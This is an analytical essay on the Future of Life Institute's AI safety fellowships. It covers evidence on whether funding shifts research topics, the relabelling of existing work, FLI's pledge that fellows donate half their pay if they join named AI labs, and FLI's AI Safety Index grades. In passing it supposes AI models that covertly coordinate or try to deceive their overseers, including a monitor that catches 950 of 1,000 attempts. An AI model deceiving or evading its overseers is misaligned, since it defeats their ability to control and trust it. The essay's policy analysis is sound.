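The field was also growing for other reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than in 2025, for 14 places. One of its fellows will study how AI agents coordinate covertly, a topic that could easily have been proposed to FLI. A rise in the number of PhD students in this area since 2021 is therefore weak evidence that any one fellowship had an effect.

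### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best estimate of what it costs to change researchers' topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also holds competitions on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each competition he studied offered roughly $2 million to $3 million.

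Comparing winners with losers would be misleading, since better scientists win more often and would have published more anyway. At the NIH, panels organized by branch of science judge the proposals, which then compete for funding from institutes organized by disease, such as the National Cancer Institute. Two equally good proposals can have different chances because one institute has less money that year. Myers compared such applicants to separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the scientist.

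*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) found that the winners published more and that their publications were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but that both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money scientists would want before changing direction at all. He looked at how much money each competition offered, how similar it was to each scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist entered. If scientists often pass up a competition slightly outside their field for one inside it that offers less money, he can infer how much they would need to be paid to change direction. He estimated that they would want roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their research, much more than any common NIH grant. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, similarity to earlier work influenced the decision to apply much more than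 money did.

The dollar figure depends on how one measures a change in research direction. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure, only that a small change requires a substantial amount. It also suggests that targeted grants may still be worth their cost because they attract more productive scientists.

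FLI offers far less. An applicant in 2022 had about a 9% chance of winning five years of stipend, worth $200,000, so the expected value of applying was about $18,000. If Myers's estimate applied to students, the fellowships would have changed almost nobody's research.

Myers's finding probably doesn't apply to FLI's fellows. Myers studied biomedical scientists with long, specialized training, and an established scientist may also have staff and equipment suited to one kind of work. A first-year PhD student in computer science can change topic by reading different papers. The $4 million would also pay for research, whereas FLI's stipend is the student's income.

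His findings apply better to professors, who do have careers built around a topic. The prospect of one student is a weak reason for them to change what their laboratory studies. So I expect the fellowships did more to help young people start in the field than to bring in established academics.

Myers noted that major science funders spend hardly any money explicitly on changing a laboratory's focus. FLI came closer to doing this than most, since enrolled students could propose to use the fellowship to switch to existential safety. It is too early to say whether such switches last after the money ends, because the first class's five-year awards run until 2027.

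FLI could borrow part of his design by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award, but the small number of fellows would make the result hard to interpret. Suppose 17 of the 21 fellows were still working on existential safety some years later, compared with 13 of 21 near-winners. Even if the award made no difference to any of these 42 people, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour about 15% of the time.

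The careers of individual fellows can show that a research topic changed, but seldom why. In 2022 Stephen Casper's topic was interpretable and robust AI, with a particular interest in finding and fixing flaws in neural networks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*. By April 2025 he was working on technical AI governance, still with FLI's support, according to his contributor page, SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He had also written for the International AI Safety Report and was a resident at Britain's AI Safety Institute. Governments had become much more interested in AI in those years, which could explain the change as well as anything in FLI's definition.

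### New names for existing work

Nanotechnology is a familiar example of scientists adopting a label because money came with it. A contributor to Slate (2016) recalled a colleague calling the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and wrote that some scientists privately admitted it was only a convenient name for what they had been doing for years. These are second-hand anecdotes, so they can't show how common the practice was.

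Rushforth, of Leiden University, studied a similar label in cancer research. "Translational" research is supposed to carry findings from the laboratory into treatment. At the site he studied, the term helped managers tell a story about the organization's impact and helped researchers meet the demands they faced when seeking grants and jobs. A count of projects called "translational" would therefore reflect how people applied for money as well as what research they did.

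A new name can still help create a field. In *Umbrella Terms*, Rip and Voß contrast nanotechnology, which became an established field under that name, with sustainability research. Several labels compete to describe sustainability research, so it is only partly established. AI existential safety looks more like sustainability research. None of the nine topics FLI announced in 2022 contains the word "existential". Oesterheld works in cooperative AI, Casper's field became technical AI governance, and Jin's lab writes about AI safety.

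Adopting a popular label can also weaken scientists' control over their field. Granqvist and Laurila studied American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 and found that popular movements outside the mainstream had first made the idea familiar. Scientists who then built on it became more vulnerable to outside intervention and less able to decide what belonged in their field. Academics who take FLI's money similarly accept a definition written by an advocacy organization, though only for as long as they want the fellowship.

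The Future of Life Institute's profile of one fellow, *Zhijing Jin*, exists in two versions, which can be compared directly for signs of relabelling. In the older version, her topic is promoting language technology for social good and connecting it with causality. She uses causal inference to make language models more robust and easier to explain, which the profile calls part of "inner alignment", and to align them with human values, which it calls part of "outer alignment". Inner alignment usually means that a system really pursues the goal it was trained on, and outer alignment that the goal is the right one. The older version therefore already used AI safety terms to describe a programme about social good.

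The current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* profile mentions "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment". It also includes research on defences against attacks on language models and a benchmark that tests whether a model's safeguards survive tampering, neither of which the older version covers.

Jin's profile still includes causality, now as one of several areas of AI safety, covering benchmarks of causal reasoning and an AI system to assist scientists. Better causal reasoning could make a model's decisions easier to check, but it also makes the model more competent, and FLI doesn't automatically count that as existential safety research. Jin seems to have both moved towards safety and kept earlier interests under that heading. The profiles can't show how much of either was due to the FLI fellowship, particularly as she had another from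 Open Philanthropy and later started her own lab.

Such changes may not mean that a fellow adjusted to the definition, as Moore's two profiles show. Both are titled *Jared Moore* and published by the Future of Life Institute. His Community profile is about human values and moral disagreement, while his fellow's profile mentions deception, one of FLI's own examples. But the Community profile is undated, so it may not be the earlier one, and someone can study moral disagreement and deception at the same time.

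The Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* discusses whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the money for nanotechnology dried up. The blogger's first reaction was that nothing would change, since scientists can be cynical about funding and might just relabel their work again. FLI's pause in 2026 allows a small test of the same question. If professors who joined the Community stop describing their work as existential safety while their papers stay the same, FLI probably changed mostly how they labeled their work. If they keep the label, the result will be harder to interpret, because other funders still pay for AI safety research.

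## The employment pledge and the grading of companies

Many of the best-paid AI safety jobs are at the companies building the most capable systems. The Future of Life Institute now requires fellowship winners to confirm a statement about such jobs. The statement is on the pages for its last PhD and postdoctoral rounds, which closed in November 2025 and January 2026.

The fellow first acknowledges FLI's assessment that moving from the fellowship to certain companies is "a net negative for humanity", even if the job is on a safety team. The assessment covers companies that are racing to build AGI or superintelligence and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation", and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. A fellow who joins one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship agrees to donate half of their gross pay each month, including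 half of any bonuses and stock options.

Fellows must be aware of FLI's assessment but don't have to agree with it. Someone who thinks safety teams do valuable work could sign honestly and later accept the cost of joining one. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity, so FLI can refuse the fellow's choice.

FLI gives no date for the pledge. The present wording can't be older than July 2023, because it names xAI, which Elon Musk announced that month. Aguirre didn't mention a pledge when Filan asked him about the fellowships in the interview released in February 2025, but they discussed the fellowships only briefly. The earliest rounds it can be tied to are therefore those of November 2025 and January 2026, and even that is slightly uncertain because FLI edited both pages after the deadlines, when it announced the 2026 pause. If the pledge began with those rounds, it applies to very few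 people, and it may be years before any of them has to act on it.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the US-China governance fellowship, which had the same November deadline, lists no such condition. A governance fellow could apparently join OpenAI's policy team without donating anything, even if the job involved lobbying against the regulation the institute wants.

### What the pledge would cost

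A former fellow who joined one of the five companies on gross pay of $400,000 a year would donate about $16,667 a month, or $200,000 a year, plus half of any stock options.

The donation is half of pay before tax, so what the fellow keeps depends heavily on tax relief. If a fellow earned $400,000 and paid 35% tax on the full salary, with no relief for donations, they would keep $400,000 − $200,000 − $140,000 = $60,000. That is less than the $80,000 (before tax) that FLI pays a postdoc. With full relief, the fellow would be about as well off as someone who earned $200,000 and donated nothing.

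Stock options are harder to divide. An option to buy 10,000 shares at $10 each is worth $400,000 once the shares reach $50, and half of that is another $200,000. But FLI doesn't explain whether the fellow should donate half of the options or half of the eventual gain, and employees of private companies often can't sell their shares when they like. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about his own move, had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, the most their employer would match, and had not yet had a chance to sell any.

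The text also gives no end date for the donations. The two-year limit applies to taking the job, so on the most literal reading, a fellow who joins a company one month after finishing would donate for as long as they worked there. Over ten years at the same pay, they would donate $2 million. If FLI meant the donations to stop two years after the fellowship, the total would be 23 monthly payments, or about $383,000. On either reading, a fellow determined to work at Anthropic could avoid the donations by spending 25 months elsewhere first.

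PhD students in AI often spend a summer as interns at these companies, and some leave their programs without a degree. Read strictly, the phrase "within 2 years of completing" the fellowship covers neither group. FLI may have intended to include them, but a student would have to ask.

### The same research at two employers

Suppose two former fellows develop the same interpretability method, which shows whether a language model is likely to deceive its overseers in new situations. One works at a university and the other at OpenAI. They run the same experiments and publish the same results.

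FLI's definition classifies research by its aim, so the work of the OpenAI researcher and the university researcher falls in the same category. The OpenAI researcher gives up half of their pay under the pledge, while the university researcher gives up nothing.

These judgements don't contradict each other. FLI claims that the OpenAI researcher's move does more harm than good, not that the researcher's work has stopped being AI existential safety research. The move could do more harm than good even if the research is excellent. For example, the researcher might help the company release a more dangerous system sooner, or make its safety efforts look better than they are. FLI's definition leaves out most side effects of this kind, but the pledge accounts for them because it concerns who employs the researcher.

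The pledge is easier to check than a research plan, since anyone can see where a person works, but it is also cruder. A researcher at a listed company who works only on containing dangerous models owes the same share as a colleague who makes them more capable.

The pledge applies to fellows, not to other members of the Community. At least one member has worked for a company FLI names. Samuel Bowman, whose profile describes his group at New York University, has led alignment research at Anthropic while on leave from his professorship. He can belong to the Community without giving up any pay, but a new fellow who joined his team soon after finishing the fellowship would have to donate half of theirs.

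### Conflicts of interest and the case for working inside

FLI says it wants the pledge to help keep the research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A conflict can begin long before a researcher changes jobs. A PhD student who hopes to earn $400,000 at Google DeepMind has a reason not to publish harsh criticism of its safety record. If the alternative is a university post at $100,000, the company job pays $300,000 more. Half the company salary would be only $100,000 more, so the pledge cuts the financial attraction by two-thirds.

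The pledge is less effective once the fellow has joined. An employee who gives away half of their options still gets richer when the company's value rises. If an equity stake worth $1 million grows by 20%, the employee keeps half of the $200,000 gain. Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove this conflict of interest, but that is up to the companies.

People in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* disagreed about how much holding equity in Anthropic matters. One suggested that a safety advocate who holds shares might persuade colleagues more easily, because a costly precaution would hurt the advocate too. Another accepted that there could be a case for refusing equity as a signal to others, but doubted that it would much improve a person's own judgement. They were not discussing FLI's pledge, and nobody seems to have published a response to it.

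Aguirre, one of FLI's leaders, told Filan that large companies without oversight were developing AGI in a "rather unsafe race dynamic". He wanted mandatory licensing for the most capable models, with stricter safety requirements as they became more powerful and an independent check before release. He compared this to the rules for aeroplanes, cars and drugs. He also described the fellowships as FLI's contribution to building the field of technical AI safety. If the people FLI trains go straight to the companies it wants to restrain, FLI is in effect paying for part of those companies' recruitment.

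There is also a serious case for safety researchers working at the companies. The companies decide how to test their models and when to release them. A safety researcher on staff can study a model before release and get a safeguard built into the product, while a university researcher may have to wait for a company to take an interest. An employee may also notice a danger the company has not disclosed.

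Whether such a move is a net negative depends largely on who would take the job if the fellow declined it. If the company hired someone equally good, it would lose little, and the fellow could do independent work that might not otherwise happen. If it hired someone worse, or nobody, its models could become more dangerous. FLI's claim that these moves are a net negative covers every kind of safety job at a company that meets FLI's two conditions, so it needs more support than the one sentence FLI gives it.

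### Which companies are covered?

Both of FLI's conditions must hold, and the one about regulation may change faster. In FLI's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, Tegmark accused American AI companies of lobbying against binding safety standards. By the summer of 2026, the companies' positions looked more mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior people from OpenAI had signed a call to pace AI development, which the FLI newsletter welcomed as "another step in the right direction".

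An executive signing a statement is not the same as a company campaigning for a law. If Anthropic did campaign for mandatory licensing, it would no longer fit FLI's description, but its name would still be in the text the fellow confirmed. A fellow could argue that the names are only examples of companies that fit, and FLI could reply that it had named Anthropic explicitly. Because a PhD fellowship lasts up to five years and the pledge runs for two more, a student may have to settle this question when the industry is quite different from the one FLI described.

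### Grades for "existential safety"

FLI also uses "existential safety" outside research, in the grades it publishes twice a year for leading AI companies. The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is existential safety. FLI hopes to create "reputational pressure" on companies by making their safety practices visible and easy to compare.

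Seven outside experts volunteered to grade the companies. They included David Krueger, who had helped define existential safety as a research subject in 2020, and Stuart Russell, the director of CHAI. They read public documents and companies' answers to a survey, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The reviewers used absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade merely by being better than its rivals. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and FLI averaged the grades.

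| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Does FLI name it in the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Existential safety was the weakest domain. On the index's scale, where a D is worth 1 point and a C is worth 2, its nine grades average 0.4. The next-weakest domains, governance and risk assessment, both average about 1.0. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute states that no company exceeds C-, which is true, but the highest grade in its own table is lower, at D+.

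The previous edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies. None got more than a D for existential safety and five failed, according to The Independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore moved up slightly, and all five that failed then have failed again. Mistral is new to the index.

The domain has four indicators. For the 2025 edition, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Index Scorecard Ranks Major AI Companies on Safety* mentions a company's strategy for existential safety and its internal monitoring and control measures. In their 2026 comments, the reviewers counted Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters trained to block dangerous requests and answers, as a constructive attempt. They gave similar credit for Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, Meta's provisions for loss of control and OpenAI's call for international institutions that could slow development. They still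 judged these efforts "entirely inadequate".

Companies failed for different reasons. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek left existential safety to government guidance, which the reviewers called "complete passivity". Mistral's leaders played down the risk.

Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, as reported in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and change, so it can't monitor all their uses the way a company that keeps its models on its own servers can. This is a fair objection to grading it on monitoring, but it doesn't justify having no strategy, since a developer that can't recall a model has more reason to decide beforehand which models are too dangerous to release.

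Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers may have missed precautions that these companies keep private. Missing answers can't explain all the failing grades, though, because Meta and Z.ai answered and also got an F.

FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. A D+ could mean that all seven gave a D+, or that four gave a C+ and three gave an F, since (4 × 2.3 + 3 × 0)/7 is about 1.3, which is a D+. Some reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

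### Good research and a bad grade

Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that the grades were low because many companies are pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. The existential safety grade therefore reflects whether a company can control what it is trying to build. Whether research meets FLI's definition of AI existential safety research depends only on what the research could contribute, so a company can get a D even if it employs many people whose research meets the definition.

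Interpretability research is the clearest case, since it can qualify under the definition. The index reviewers questioned the industry's reliance on it because "detection is not prevention", and they advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Suppose a company's monitor flags 950 of a model's 1,000 attempts to deceive its overseers. If the company stops the model each time, 50 attempts get through, but if it only records the warnings, all 1,000 do, even though the research behind the monitor is equally good.

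A company can also improve its grade through actions other than research. OpenAI's call for international institutions counted in its favour, but a public statement is not research, so it could not meet FLI's definition.

The pledge also doesn't take the grades into account. A fellow who joined Anthropic, which has the best overall grade, would donate the same half of their pay as one who joined xAI, which has one of the worst. If FLI wanted its fellows to add to the pressure on companies to improve, it could have asked for less from those who joined a company with a better grade. Mistral and DeepSeek have the two lowest overall scores, but a fellow who joined either would first have to work out whether the company met FLI's two conditions.

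The Future of Life Institute index page also recommends that xAI "build a substantial safety team". A fellow who soon joined that team would, in FLI's assessment, be doing more harm than good. The recommendation rests on criticisms from reviewers who may not share FLI's view of such jobs, and xAI could hire people FLI has never funded. But if every safety researcher accepted FLI's assessment, xAI would have nobody to hire for the team.

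The same index offers some support for FLI's position. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. All four companies employ safety researchers, who evidently could not hold them to those pledges, though nobody knows how much further the companies would have gone without those researchers.
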